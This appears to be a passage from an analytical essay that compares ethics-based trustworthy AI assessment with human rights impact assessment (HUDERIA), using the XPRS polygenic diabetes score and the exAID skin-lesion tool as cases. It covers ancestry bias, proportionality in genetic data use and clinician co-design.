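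| Equality and non-discrimination | Feedback mainly from elite hospitals | Lower accuracy for other ancestries | – | No statement of whom the score suits | Bias across populations | Lapsed maintenance in poorer hospitals | Use on other populations without safeguards |
| Thought, religion and belief | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Health and social protection | Unclear clinical role | Accuracy that falls over time | – | Explanations doctors can't use | Data from people with good access to care | Training and workload | No owner for maintenance |
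| Children | – | Estimates that may not hold as a child grows | – | Results that families take as certain | – | – | – |
| Environment | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Property | – | – | Sale of genetic data | – | – | – | – |
| Arts, sciences, culture | – | – | – | – | Unequal benefit from genetics | – | – |

The two assessments overlap most on integrity, privacy, equality and health. Three rows are empty, which may only mean that nobody looked there. The column for societal and environmental well-being is almost empty too, because the groups mapped only one of the 21 issues, maintenance, to it. The entry on training and workload comes from a tension that the health care group recorded under another issue.

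### Lower accuracy for people of other ancestries

The clearest overlap concerns patients whose ancestry is neither Korean nor Japanese. The ethics group asked what limits the training data impose and mapped the issue to fairness and robustness. The health care group called it algorithmic bias and mapped it to fairness and transparency. The technology group wanted the software to warn doctors when a patient's data fall outside the range of the training population, and mapped this to transparency, robustness and accountability. Together, the three groups mapped the issue to four of the seven requirements. The rights analysis treated it as a matter of equality and non-discrimination.

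The problem has a biological basis. *Clinical use of polygenic scores in type 2 diabetes* explains that populations differ in how common variants are, how strongly they are associated with disease, and which of them people tend to inherit together. Most known diabetes variants have similar effects everywhere, but researchers have found some specific to one ancestry, including variants in the gene PAX4 in East Asians.

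Scores vary a lot in how much accuracy they lose. *Genome‐wide association and polygenic risk score estimation of type 2 diabetes mellitus* tested scores on 957 Vietnamese people. A score based on East Asian data explained 8.4% of the variation in their liability to diabetes, compared with 5.7% for one based on European data. *Polygenic risk score for type 2 diabetes shows context-dependent effects across populations* applied one multi-ancestry score to several groups. An increase of one standard deviation in the score was associated with 1.45 times the odds of diabetes in people of African descent and 3.51 times in American Indians and Alaska Natives, although the second group was small and the confidence interval for its estimate runs from 2.41 to 5.10.

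A score developed in one population can still be useful in another. *Associations of polygenic risk scores for type 2 diabetes with metabolic measures* tested seven scores on Pacific Islanders from Guam and Saipan. All seven were associated with diabetes, and the one with the strongest association came from European data. None of these studies tested the score behind XPRS. Its developers checked it abroad only on people of East Asian ancestry, so nobody knows how much worse it would perform for a patient of European or African descent.

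"Lower accuracy" is also too vague. *Three open questions in polygenic score portability* found that people's genetic distance from the sample used to build a score only weakly predicted the score's accuracy for an individual, and that socioeconomic measures predicted it about as well. For type 2 diabetes, precision (the share of flagged people who have the disease) stayed roughly constant as genetic distance grew, while recall (the share of people with the disease whom the score flags) rose.

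Suppose, for example, that two groups of 1,000 people each include 100 people with diabetes. In the group close to the training sample, the score flags 100 people, 30 of whom have diabetes. In the distant group, it flags 150, of whom 45 have diabetes. Precision is 30% in both groups. Recall is higher in the distant group (45% rather than 30%), but so is the number of false alarms (105 rather than 70). A doctor who worries about missed cases would say that the score works better in the distant group, but a patient with a false alarm might disagree. The Council of Europe's questions on performance are useful here because answering them requires assessors to look beyond overall accuracy and consider who bears each type of error.

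Ancestry affects the explanation as well as the score, though none of the groups listed its effect on the explanation as a separate issue. Kim and Lee compare each contribution with a reference population's average. In the earlier invented example, the average was 0.8 copies of variant A, so the variant contributed 0.30 × (2 − 0.8) = +0.36. If the average in the patient's own population is 1.6 copies, the correct contribution is 0.30 × (2 − 1.6) = +0.12. Even if every effect size were right, using the wrong reference population would make XPRS show three times the correct contribution and place the patient 0.44 above average instead of 0.20.

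The remedy depends on which heading the team starts from. For robustness, a warning may be enough, because a doctor who sees it can disregard the score. For fairness, the developers have to measure how well the score works in each group and publish the results. The health care group also suggested wider margins of error and caveats for isolated native populations. These measures prevent false results but still leave some patients without a usable score, which is an equality problem.

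According to the Council of Europe, bias is likely to lead to discrimination when it relates to a protected characteristic and someone acts on the biased output. XPRS may already be biased, but no clinic has acted on its scores. Discrimination would become likely if a clinic offered extra glucose tests only to people with high scores, and people of other ancestries who needed the tests scored too low to get them.

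A warning based on ancestry could also miss people for whom the score works badly. The health care group pointed out that the biobank participants had regular access to health care, unlike many patients. A poor farmer in rural Korea could pass the genetic check and still get an unreliable score. The rights analysis identified rural East Asians and people on low incomes as groups at risk, which gives the developers a reason to test for more than ancestry.

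### Children and the right to benefit from science

Some findings came mainly from one assessment, but this doesn't prove that only one method could have produced them. The same seven people held the ethics discussion and did the rights analysis, so they may have left something out of one list because it was already in the other.

None of the 21 issues mentions children. The seven requirements have no heading for them, while HUDERIA includes an area of concern about children and a specific question about whether they will use the system or be affected by it. XPRS could affect children if doctors used it to predict risk within families. Beuthan and colleagues warn that families may take a score as certain, that an estimate made in childhood may not hold later, and that hearing it may change how children see themselves. They recommend that a professional always interpret the result, explain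 it in language suited to the child's age, and put it in the context of lifestyle and family history.

Clinics might still want to test early. In *Polygenic risk score for type 2 diabetes shows context-dependent effects across populations*, people with diabetes in the top tenth of scores were diagnosed 8.9 years earlier, on average, than those in the bottom tenth. But this comparison covers only people who developed the disease, so it doesn't show that testing a child would help. The Council of Europe says that children depend on others and have limited ability to consent or seek redress. Parents who have an eight-year-old tested also take away the child's chance to decide as an adult not to know their risk.

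The ethics group considered the right to benefit from science because it began its rights analysis with the good that XPRS might do. Beuthan and colleagues describe this as a right to share in the results of scientific discovery without discrimination, and they note that AI could improve diagnosis in places with few resources. This right changes the question about ancestry, because labelling the tool "for Korean and Japanese patients only" would make it safer but still give other patients nothing from the research. The group suggested that the approach's success in Korea might justify investment in places that medicine and science have neglected.

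The team would not have found this right by following HUDERIA's lists. The Council of Europe places the right under arts, sciences, culture and language, an area it does not suggest for public healthcare or private biomedical services. The lists are only illustrative, and a team that treated them as complete would have missed one of the more interesting findings.

### The right not to know and when to tell a patient

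In the ethics discussion, the group raised the right not to know, a person's right to remain ignorant of their genetic risk. They asked whether people could refuse DNA testing, whether people would be clearly told about that option, and how this would work in a screening programme compared with a test for one patient. A patient who asks a doctor for a test has made a choice, but in a national programme that tests everyone by default, people may have to find out how to opt out before they know what the test could reveal.

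The rights analysis came close to this in its recommendation to protect people's right to choose whether to use the tool. But refusing a test is different from not wanting to hear the result, because someone might give DNA for research and never want to know their own score. The ethics group also asked whether patients would learn only about diabetes or about their whole genome, and whether they could choose which.

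The ethics group mapped the right not to know to privacy and transparency. Transparency is an odd choice because it usually means giving people more information, which this right allows them to refuse. The mapping works if transparency means telling people before the test that they have this choice, but it works badly if a developer concludes that every patient should get a full explanation. This conflict does not appear in the ethics group's tables because, unlike the other two groups' tables, they have no column for tensions.

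Deciding when to tell a patient is also hard, because risk has no natural cut-off. A hospital with risk scores for 10,000 patients would call 1,000 people if it contacted the top 10% and 500 if it contacted the top 5%. The patients ranked 500th and 501st have almost the same risk, but under the stricter rule only the 500th gets a call. Beuthan and colleagues raise the question without proposing a threshold. They map it to transparency, although the choice also depends on how many follow-up tests the hospital can offer and whether the patients wanted to know.

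### Warnings and maintenance

Only the technology group worked through the problem of out-of-distribution data, meaning data unlike those used to build the system. It wanted XPRS to warn doctors about such data and to show how certain each prediction is. To make the warnings possible, the developers would have to define the range of the training population. If the range is too narrow, doctors will see so many warnings that they stop paying attention, and if it is too wide, unreliable scores will get through. The group left open whether the doctor or the developer would be to blame if someone ignored a warning.

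The tool needs maintenance because reference databases, effect sizes and clinical standards change, even though a patient's DNA does not. The group recommended a plan that covers software versions, criteria for retraining, and documentation. It also proposed that if accuracy falls below a medically acceptable level, the tool should notify doctors, developers and authorities, and nobody should use it until the developers fix it. Beuthan and colleagues do not set that level, which could interrupt care often if it is strict or leave a poor score in use for months if it is lenient. They also ask whether the vendor, the hospital or the regulator would be responsible in the long run, and warn that hospitals with few resources would suffer most if maintenance lapsed.

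HUDERIA covers much of this. The Council of Europe's questions about design and development include how quickly the data might change and whether anyone regularly re-evaluates the system. The XPRS team published no answers to these questions, so the fact that its rights findings don't mention maintenance is weak evidence that the method can't identify maintenance problems.

A rights analysis could also add patient follow-up to the maintenance plan. Beuthan and colleagues cite evidence that people at high risk according to one genetic score may not be at high risk according to another. An update to XPRS could therefore move a patient out of the high-risk group years after a doctor recommended medication. A technical plan would record the new version, but someone also has to decide whether to call the patient back.

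### The areas the team did not take up

The team singled out four of the Council of Europe's eight areas for public healthcare: integrity and dignity, privacy, equality, and children. It treated health as a benefit and didn't discuss liberty, belief or the environment. It also described XPRS as a possible private service, and the Council's list for private biomedical services includes property instead of belief.

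The right to health is probably the most serious omission, because a tool meant to improve health can also damage it. The team mentioned false reassurance, but in the rights analysis it linked this to unreliable predictions for groups missing from the training data. A low score can also falsely reassure people when the tool works as intended. In the Korean study, 3.6% of people in the bottom tenth of scores already had diabetes. If they skipped a glucose test because of a low score, XPRS would have harmed their health. If the team had assessed health as a right at risk, it would have given this problem its own entry.

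Diabetes screening could affect liberty and movement if it creates a large store of genomes. The police might want to search the store for a suspect or a suspect's relatives, but the team's entry on repurposing mentions only insurance and employment. The Council of Europe warns about authorities using inferences from personal data to justify arrests, even when the inferences are wrong. The likelihood of police use would depend on national law and on whether the hospital keeps the genomes.

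Considering freedom of belief could have strengthened the discussion of the right not to know, because some people may refuse genetic testing for reasons of religion or conscience. Freedom of belief also matters after the test, when a lifestyle programme might recommend meals that conflict with a patient's religious diet or fail to account for fasting. Talking to a few patients would probably reveal these problems sooner than a legal analysis.

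Assessing the right to property would have drawn attention to whether researchers can sell the genetic data, which the ethics group asked under privacy. Privacy law may limit such a sale, but it doesn't settle who should profit from a product built on other people's DNA. The environmental entry for XPRS itself would probably have been short, because calculating a weighted sum takes little computing. Testing a whole population would use far more laboratory material and energy, so a national programme would need a separate estimate.

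### The issue without a requirement

The ethics group could not map one of its ten issues, "social aspects", which was a reminder to consider the existing debate about genetic testing and screening. Beuthan and colleagues say they left it unmapped because it covers a broad range of questions beyond the EU guidelines.

This is only partly convincing, because the guidelines do cover social impact, and the ethics group mapped no issues to it. The larger problem is that "social aspects" describes a whole field of debate, which nobody can test or fix. Part of it did appear in the rights analysis, as the risk that genetic scores could entrench biological essentialism (the belief that biology fixes what groups of people are like). The ethics group could have mapped this risk to social impact as a separate issue, along with questions such as whether a high score leads people to blame patients for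 becoming ill.

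## Whether one assessment can replace the other

A hospital with little time might ask why it should do two assessments when their findings overlap so much. The argument for skipping the rights assessment has three premises:

1. The seven requirements rest on fundamental rights.
2. Every right that health AI can affect falls under at least one requirement.
3. Placing a harm under a requirement treats the harm as the right would.

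If these premises are true, a team that has worked through the requirements has already checked the system's impact on people's rights. The last premise is the weakest, because human rights law has its own rules for deciding when a benefit can justify limiting a right.

### Where the requirements come from and what they cover

The requirements are linked to rights. In *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), the EU expert group calls its questionnaire "firmly grounded in the protection of people's fundamental rights" and traces these rights to the EU treaties, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and international law. Beuthan and colleagues see a looser connection. They note that human rights protection is one of the ten principles in Korea's national AI ethics guidelines, but call it "implicit" in the European ones. That seems a little harsh, since fundamental rights are the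 first sub-requirement in the 2019 European guidelines.

ALTAI can be based on fundamental rights without assessing a system's impact on them. Similarly, hospital hygiene rules are based on microbiology, but following them does not test anyone for an infection. The expert group, which says ALTAI is based on fundamental rights, seems to have understood this distinction, because it recommends a separate rights assessment before an owner starts on ALTAI.

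The claim about coverage is true of the 2019 guidelines only because "fundamental rights" is itself a sub-requirement, so every right falls under it. Such a broad heading doesn't help a team notice particular rights, and someone still has to go through them one by one. The 2020 questionnaire no longer has that sub-requirement, so the claim lacks even this support there.

The remaining headings are broad enough to cover most of the harms XPRS might cause, but they are less reliable for prompting a team to think of those harms. None of the XPRS team's 21 issues mentioned children, for example. Much longer lists can also have gaps. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) counts 23 rights that the EU AI Act identifies and argues that AI can affect others as well. HUDERIA's illustrative list of areas doesn't guarantee that a team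 will think of every harm either.

### Weighing a tension and limiting a right

Suppose a team has identified every harm and placed each one under a suitable requirement. When two requirements conflict, the team resolves this by weighing them against each other, and neither has priority at the start.

Human rights law starts from the right at stake. Privacy, for example, is a qualified right, so a public authority may interfere with it only under certain conditions. Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the interference must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim such as protecting health, and be necessary in a democratic society. The last condition includes proportionality, which many courts assess by asking whether the measure helps to achieve the aim, whether a less intrusive measure would work as well, and, if not, whether the benefit is large enough to justify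 the intrusion.

The EU Charter sets similar conditions and adds that any limit must respect the essence of the right. South Korea is not a party to either document, but a hospital in Seoul could not dismiss the test as purely European, because Article 37 of the South Korean constitution also allows the state to restrict rights only by law, only when necessary for certain purposes, and never in their essential content.

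| | Tension between requirements | Limit on a qualified right |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Both values count and neither has priority | The right prevails unless someone justifies the interference |
| Who must make the case | The team explains its trade-off | Whoever interferes with the right |
| No basis in law | A separate matter from the trade-off | The interference fails, whatever its benefits |
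| A less intrusive alternative | The team may consider it | If it works as well, it rules out the interference |
| Large benefits | Can outweigh the other value | Count only if the other conditions are met |

Some rights allow no interference, such as the prohibition of torture and inhuman or degrading treatment in Article 3 of the Convention. No gain in accuracy or efficiency could therefore justify a system that subjected patients to such treatment. This matters for software that helps decide when staff restrain psychiatric patients, but much less for XPRS, which mainly raises questions about privacy, equality and health.

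Law, like ethics, involves weighing competing considerations. Judges do this in the final step of the proportionality test, and they often disagree about the answer. The law adds conditions that come before this step, and it requires whoever wants to limit a right to justify doing so.

One good defence of the trustworthy AI assessment is that its guidelines require a system to be lawful, so an interference that fails the legal test also fails the assessment. This is correct in principle, but the team then has to apply the legal test, which means doing a rights assessment under another name. In practice, the lawful component gets little attention. Beuthan and colleagues did review Korean and European law, but they state that their review was not meant to ensure compliance.

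The other reply is that the expert group also recognises limits to weighing. It has a rule against proceeding without an ethically acceptable trade-off, and it accepts in the 2019 guidelines that certain fundamental rights are absolute and cannot be balanced against other considerations, giving human dignity as its example.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who belonged to the expert group, did not think this went far enough. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reports that industry representatives, who held 23 of the group's 52 seats, pushed to have the term "red lines" removed. In the final version, the group wrote instead about tensions and the need to weigh and document them. Metzinger complained that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable principles. His complaint is too strong, given the passage on human dignity, but he had a point, because without named red lines the owner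 of a system decides in practice when it has reached one.

### Whether HUDERIA is any different

HUDERIA also weighs benefits against risks, but its triage includes a separate test of compatibility with human rights that benefits cannot override. This test is the Council of Europe's answer to the objection that HUDERIA treats rights no differently from a tension. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, calls for the same safeguard in the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment. It says participants should always be able to see a deployment halted or refused if it crosses a red line or if nobody can justify its effect on rights as proportionate.

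This answer is good but incomplete. The Council of Europe lists the treaty articles that may apply, but not the conditions for limiting the rights in them. A team without a human rights lawyer could easily read "incompatible" as "very risky" and go back to weighing. Even the XPRS ethics group, which included legal scholars, did not test any of its four areas of concern against these conditions in its published findings. The Dutch government's FRAIA is closer to the legal test because it includes steps for suitability, necessity and proportionality.

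A rights assessment can also go wrong by looking only for damage. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) criticises the EU AI Act's version for concentrating on harm that may infringe rights, and so dealing with the rights themselves only indirectly. HUDERIA's severity ratings are open to a similar criticism. Suppose a hospital keeps its patients' genomes without permission and nobody ever opens the files. A team might rate the harm as slight because it would be hard to name anyone who is worse off, but the hospital has still interfered with every patient's privacy.

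### How much of a patient's genome the score should use

The XPRS health care group asked whether the tool uses more genetic data than it needs. It described a tension between robustness and privacy, because adding variants may make the score slightly more accurate for some patients while exposing more of everyone's genome. It proposed calculating the score with different numbers of variants to see whether the larger versions predict diabetes substantially better. The group has not published results, so the figures below are invented.

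A hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 will develop diabetes within ten years. It can offer close follow-up to 1,000 people and picks those with the highest predicted risk. The better the prediction, the more future diabetes patients the hospital picks.

| Variants used per patient (invented) | Future cases among the 1,000 picked | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the usual risk factors | 250 | – |
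| 1,000 | 300 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 308 | 8 |
| 1,000,000 | 310 | 2 |

Genetic data help the hospital find 60 more cases, 50 from the first 1,000 variants and 10 from the other 999,000.

A team that treats this as a tension asks whether ten more cases are worth the extra exposure. One team might say yes because ten people get earlier treatment and the hospital encrypts its files, while another might say no because 10,000 people would have to reveal far more about themselves. Both would have followed the guidelines as long as they documented their reasons.

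A team that starts from the right to privacy has to ask its questions in order, beginning with whether there is a legal basis. If the law requires consent and patients agreed only to a diabetes test, the hospital can't keep a million variants for unspecified future research, even if the large version found 500 more cases. The team then considers the aim. Preventing diabetes clearly counts as protecting health, but keeping data because it might be useful one day is a different aim that needs its own justification.

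The team then checks whether the additional variants help at all. The difference between 308 and 310 could easily be due to chance, so the hospital would have to repeat the comparison on other patients. If the difference disappeared, increasing the number of variants from 100,000 to 1,000,000 would fail this check before any weighing began.

Necessity is harder to assess. The version with 1,000 variants is less intrusive than the largest one but finds ten fewer cases, so the team has to look for other ways to find those ten people. Suppose adding a routine blood sugar result to the 1,000-variant version raises the total to 312. The hospital then has no need for the million variants, however little weight it gives to privacy. A team that had framed the problem as accuracy against privacy might never have considered the blood test, because adding it does not mean choosing between the two.

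If no such alternative exists, the team has to judge whether ten more cases justify the intrusion, and its members may disagree, as the other team's did. The two approaches can therefore lead to the same number of variants. But for the first team, a large enough gain in accuracy can always outweigh other concerns, while the second can't use accuracy to make up for a missing legal basis or an unnecessary intrusion.

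Neither team should assume that a smaller score solves the privacy problem. The smaller file would reveal less about the patient's risk of other diseases, but it would not be anonymous, because a thousand variants are more than enough to single out one person. Laboratories commonly measure hundreds of thousands of variants at once, and if the hospital stores that full file, patients gain very little from a score that uses fewer of them.

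In the XPRS assessment, however, the demand for proportionality came from the health care group, during the trustworthy AI assessment. According to Beuthan and colleagues, the group wanted XPRS to use only the smallest set of variants "that passes proportionality and accuracy tests", and to justify any larger set by its value for clinical decisions. It also warned that habits of storing and sharing data tend to persist once a project has established them, so the prototype stage is the right time to ask about proportionality. The rights analysis listed data minimisation, or using no more data than the purpose requires, among legal obligations, but its privacy recommendation covered security and encryption, which protect data the hospital already has.

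So the third premise can hold when assessors already use the legal way of thinking, but the framework does not ensure that they do. The health care group did not say what would pass its proportionality test, and another group could have mapped the issue to privacy, recommended encryption and done nothing more. When the expert group raises necessity and proportionality in its sample questions for a rights assessment, published by the Insight Centre, it asks only whether the owner has a process for assessing them.

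### Whether a rights assessment covers trustworthiness

Conversely, a hospital might do only the rights assessment and assume that it also covers trustworthiness, because COBRA includes a long list of technical risk factors.

Besides data quality and maintenance, the Council of Europe asks whether attackers could corrupt the training data or reconstruct it from the model. It also asks about techniques that are hard to explain, independent evaluation, energy use, and whether a human can review or override an output. Nearly all of the seven requirements for trustworthy AI have a counterpart in COBRA, so on coverage, the case for replacing the trustworthy AI assessment with the human rights one is stronger than the case for the opposite.

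However, in COBRA a technical weakness matters only if it makes harm to people's rights, democracy or the rule of law more likely. Suppose a laboratory buys a program to organise the samples in its freezers. The program could be unreliable and almost impossible to maintain without threatening anyone's rights, so a HUDERIA team could properly stop after triage even though the program was bad. This gap is smaller for a tool like XPRS because most of its errors could affect a patient, but some faults would mainly waste a doctor's time.

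A team may also ask the right technical question without being able to judge the answer. COBRA warns that accuracy alone can hide weaknesses and asks whether the developers chose suitable measures. In Fryslân, the developers of the heathland model had an accuracy measure, but it took the technical group to notice that it counted some large errors as correct. A team of lawyers could have asked COBRA's question and been falsely reassured by the accuracy figure. The Council of Europe tries to prevent this by recommending a multidisciplinary team, with expertise in data science and testing where appropriate. This is good advice, but following it makes the rights assessment much more like a Z-Inspection.

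The Council of Europe leaves medical safety and cybersecurity outside HUDERIA, to their own regulatory frameworks. A team may use other assessments and certifications as supporting evidence, but "they do not replace or merge with" the HUDERIA analysis. This wording is a reason not to replace either assessment with the other. It also seems to conflict with the Council's statement that organisations can use HUDERIA together with other frameworks. A sensible reading is that a team can use the same meetings, experts and evidence for both assessments, as long as it reports a separate conclusion about rights and not just a single combined score.

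Finally, some choices respect everyone's rights and are still bad. A hospital could obtain a patient's consent, protect the data properly and then send a high genetic risk score by text message on a Friday evening. It would be hard to name a right that this violates, but most doctors would consider it a poor way to treat someone. The expert group, quoted in Access Now's *Algorithmic accountability*, similarly says that even after an organisation has complied with legally enforceable rights, ethical reflection can help it decide what it should do with a technology, and not just what it can do.

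If dignity covers every unkind or careless act, assessors can no longer use it to separate what a hospital must not do from what it would be better to avoid. That is the risk of reading dignity generously enough to cover the text message, even if human rights are moral as well as legal ideas.

### What critics say about each kind of assessment

Replacement is more tempting for someone who thinks that one of the two assessments is worth little anyway, and both have severe critics.

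Critics of ethics assessments complain mainly that nothing forces an organisation to take them seriously. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, objects that people do not agree on ethical standards and that ethics guidelines are always voluntary. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes the criticism that ALTAI provides no criterion for passing and leaves businesses to assess themselves. The worst case is "ethics washing", in which a company makes ethical commitments to look responsible and keep regulators away.

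Metzinger applied this term to the guidelines he had helped to write. In the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he also calls the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Yet he considers the guidelines the best in the world on their subject. His objection to the name is reasonable but does little to weaken the method. Much of the Copenhagen assessment, for example, concerned how dispatchers and the emergency service used the software.

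*Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, by Gavornik, Podroužek and colleagues, draws on work with AI teams and finds ALTAI suitable as the core of an ethics assessment, but in need of additional tools in several areas. This supports supplementing the questionnaire, which a rights assessment could do. Replacing ALTAI with HUDERIA would not make assessment mandatory, because HUDERIA is voluntary too. However, the rights behind HUDERIA are binding, so a patient may have a legal claim even if the hospital never did an assessment.

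Some people find rights assessments vague, and with good reason, because HUDERIA sets no thresholds and two competent teams could follow it and rate the same harm differently. Others find them legalistic. Timelex's *Unlocking Ethical AI*, a law firm's guide, explains that assessors need to know how legislation and case law interpret fundamental rights, so a nurse or patient might conclude that they have nothing to contribute. But Timelex also says that the work requires various kinds of expertise, and a lawyer who knows privacy case law may not know how to interpret an XPRS plot.

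It is hard to fix one of these problems without making another worse. More specific questions would make an assessment less vague but easier to complete without thinking. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, calls the temptation to reduce the EU's rights assessment to a simple checklist "strong and inherently dangerous". CECU therefore wants the details of each deployment, and not only a closed questionnaire, to shape the discussion. It also wants organisations to address the concerns people raise and explain their decisions. These steps would make it harder to disguise an assessment done as a formality, but they would take more time and make assessments harder to compare.

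An assessment that starts well can also become a formality if nobody revisits it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) argues that it should not be a "one-off compliance document". Organisations should track errors, discriminatory outcomes, workload, security incidents and complaints, and update the assessment when the model, the provider or the context changes. Regulators, workers' representatives and affected communities would need enough information to check whether the safeguards work. For XPRS, a patient group could then see how often the score had been wrong, and for whom, without relying on the hospital's assurance.

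Much of this debate is still about design. Masai, Carta and Arnaldi, in *Governing AI Through Assessment*, analyse the EU's rights assessment as an instrument of governance before the obligation to carry it out has taken effect, so they can examine only what it is meant to achieve. The Dutch pilots of FRAIA offer some experience, and Digital Government's *FRAIA Useful Tool for Human Rights Conversation* (2024) reports that the assessment often left a good impression despite earlier scepticism.

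This is a fair answer to anyone who expected officials to find the exercise pointless, but it is weak evidence that the exercise is more than a formality, because people can enjoy a discussion that changes nothing, and the report comes from the government that commissioned FRAIA. It would be more useful to know how many systems organisations changed, delayed or abandoned after an assessment, and why. Policymakers' caution about Fryslân's heathland model is also weak evidence for rights assessments, because the team had used both kinds of assessment and its strongest objections were technical.

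## What clinicians contribute as co-designers and what they cannot

Assessors have a better chance of changing a system while its developers are still designing it. Co-design uses this opportunity by involving users and other stakeholders in design decisions throughout. The users of health AI are mostly clinicians. They know what happens in a consultation, which developers often don't, but they don't experience it as patients do.

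### What counts as co-design

People can take part in a design project without having much say in it. In *Designing for Complementarity*, Rubegni, Ayoub and colleagues (2024) distinguish four roles. A user works as usual while the developers watch. A tester tries an early version and tells the developers whether it is acceptable and easy to use. An informant gives ideas and feedback when the developers ask for them. A co-design partner is an equal in the design process and joins before there is a fully working prototype.

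People who are consulted are mostly informants, because the developers ask for their opinions but make the decisions themselves. Assessors using HUDERIA engage affected persons for a different purpose, which is to learn what the system could do to people who may never use it and may not want to help design it.

| Form of involvement | Who takes part | What it can change | Example for XPRS |
|---|---|---|---|
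| User testing | People who would use the tool | Details of an existing version | Doctors interpret sample plots while the developers note their mistakes |
| Consultation | Anyone whose opinion the developers want | Whatever the developers agree to change | A diabetes specialist comments on a draft list of uses |
| Co-design | Users and other stakeholders, as partners | The tool's purpose as well as its details | Doctors, patients and developers decide together which decision the tool should support |
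| Engagement of affected persons | People whose rights the tool may affect | The assessment of harm, and so whether to go ahead | A patient's sister explains what an unwanted result would mean for her |

A project's name doesn't reliably show how much influence clinicians had. Rubegni and colleagues worked with a Swiss hospital network on a tool to help doctors diagnose thyroid disease. They aimed for full participation and involved eight people, including two clinicians and three medical technicians, but they describe the prototype as only "partially co-designed" because the clinicians acted as informants. The doctors in the XPRS assessment also seem closer to informants than to partners, since a working prototype existed before the assessment began.

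### A skin cancer tool whose purpose changed

*Co-Design of a Trustworthy AI System in Healthcare* (2021) describes an earlier Z-Inspection project in which doctors had more influence on a tool's purpose. The team assessed exAID, a prototype from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). ExAID was an add-on for neural networks that check images of moles and other skin lesions for melanoma. It measured features that dermatologists already look for, such as irregular dots or a bluish-white veil, then wrote a short explanation and marked the relevant areas of the image. The engineers hoped that doctors would accept a computer's diagnosis more readily if they could see the reasons for it.

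Thirty-five experts, including doctors, philosophers, lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists, took part in three online workshops. They then continued working in groups of three to five. Their first question was whether anyone needed the system.

Two dermatologists on the team saw some value in a diagnosis with an explanation, because doctors are used to asking colleagues for a second opinion with reasons. However, they described their daily problem differently from the engineers. A dermatologist has to decide whether to remove a lesion, and doctors remove between about 6 and 22 lesions for every melanoma they find. A tool that spared patients some of these operations would be very helpful.

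The dermatologists also found a weakness in the explanations. Their profession has no uniformly accepted criteria for reading such images, and many dermatologists learn from books or weekend courses. An explanation in "dermatologists' terms" may therefore convince one dermatologist and puzzle another. An engineer who took the criteria from a textbook would have had little reason to suspect this.

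Two specialists in evidence-based medicine raised the problem of overdiagnosis, which means correctly diagnosing a condition that would never have harmed the patient. An Australian study estimated that in 2012, 54% of melanoma diagnoses in women and 58% in men were overdiagnoses. Doctors can't yet tell which early melanomas will spread, so they remove most of them.

Overdiagnosis can make a useless tool look good. Suppose doctors in a region diagnose 100 melanomas a year and 10 of these patients die, a survival rate of 90%. A new tool then finds another 100 melanomas, all harmless. Now 10 out of 200 patients die and survival rises to 95%, but the tool has saved nobody, and 100 people have had a cancer diagnosis and surgery they didn't need. The specialists therefore wanted to judge detection by melanoma deaths in the whole population, not by the survival rate of those diagnosed.

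Medical facts also complicated the debate about fairness. The training images included no darker skin. One argument was that this could be justified because melanoma is 20 to 30 times less common in Black people than in white people. But Black people who get melanoma are more likely to die of it, partly because they tend to be diagnosed later. The team did not settle the question, but without the doctors it might have missed some of these facts.

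The discussions led DFKI to redefine the system's main aim, which is a larger change than making a heatmap clearer. DFKI's engineers had not previously addressed overdiagnosis, and they now knew that they had to do so before anyone used the system. The change came from doctors who disagreed with one another, so a project with a single dermatologist might have missed it.

Patients had less influence. No patient group took part in this phase, and three of the team's own experts presented the "patient view". One was a journalist who writes about public acceptance of AI and had gone through skin checks for his research. The three asked for explanations in everyday language, reasons specific to the patient, and access to medical support for anyone who receives a worrying result. They also proposed focus groups with real patients, and the team planned to include patient groups in the next phase.

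The team also planned to produce a new design, validate it, build and test a prototype, and monitor it in use. The published results end with the new aim, so they don't show whether the doctors' advice led to a better tool. Evidence from real clinics is still scarce in this field. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* (2026) reports that most studies of AI for skin lesions test it offline on existing images.

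### What the XPRS health care group found

The health care group in the XPRS assessment raised six issues, and four of them depend heavily on knowing how clinics work. Each informs both the trustworthy AI assessment and the rights assessment, but in different ways.

Nobody had specified which medical decision the score should support, who should use it or when. Beuthan and colleagues warn that XPRS could become "an attractive visualization without a defined decision context". Each possible use needs a different display and different evidence. A clinic screening a population has to know whom to call in, while a doctor giving lifestyle advice has to know what the patient can change.

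A stated purpose would let the trustworthy AI assessors check whether doctors use the score as intended and whether the benefit is worth the extra work. In the rights assessment, informed consent depends on it, because a patient can't meaningfully agree to a test if the doctor can't say what the result will lead to. The purpose also affects how severe the harm from a misleading score would be, since one unnecessary glucose test does much less harm than years of unnecessary medication.

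XPRS can show a doctor exactly how much one gene raised a patient's score. Even if the figure is accurate, a doctor with a few minutes left can do very little with it, and the patient may conclude that she has a defective gene. The health care group wanted separate explanations for doctors and patients, shown alongside factors such as weight, smoking, diet and exercise.

The thyroid tool designed by Rubegni and colleagues suggests why those other factors are useful. One of its methods shows how a result would change if the patient's data were different. Patients can't change their genes, but they could use this information about weight or smoking to decide what to do next.

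This finding changes the trustworthy AI assessment's test of transparency from whether the information is on the screen to whether the reader understands it. It is just as important for consent. The ethics group wanted patients to have "a real opportunity to make an informed decision" and warned that time pressure and the doctor's greater knowledge could prevent this. According to the health care group, patients could lose that opportunity even if everyone is honest, because they may hear an accurate explanation, not understand it and agree anyway.

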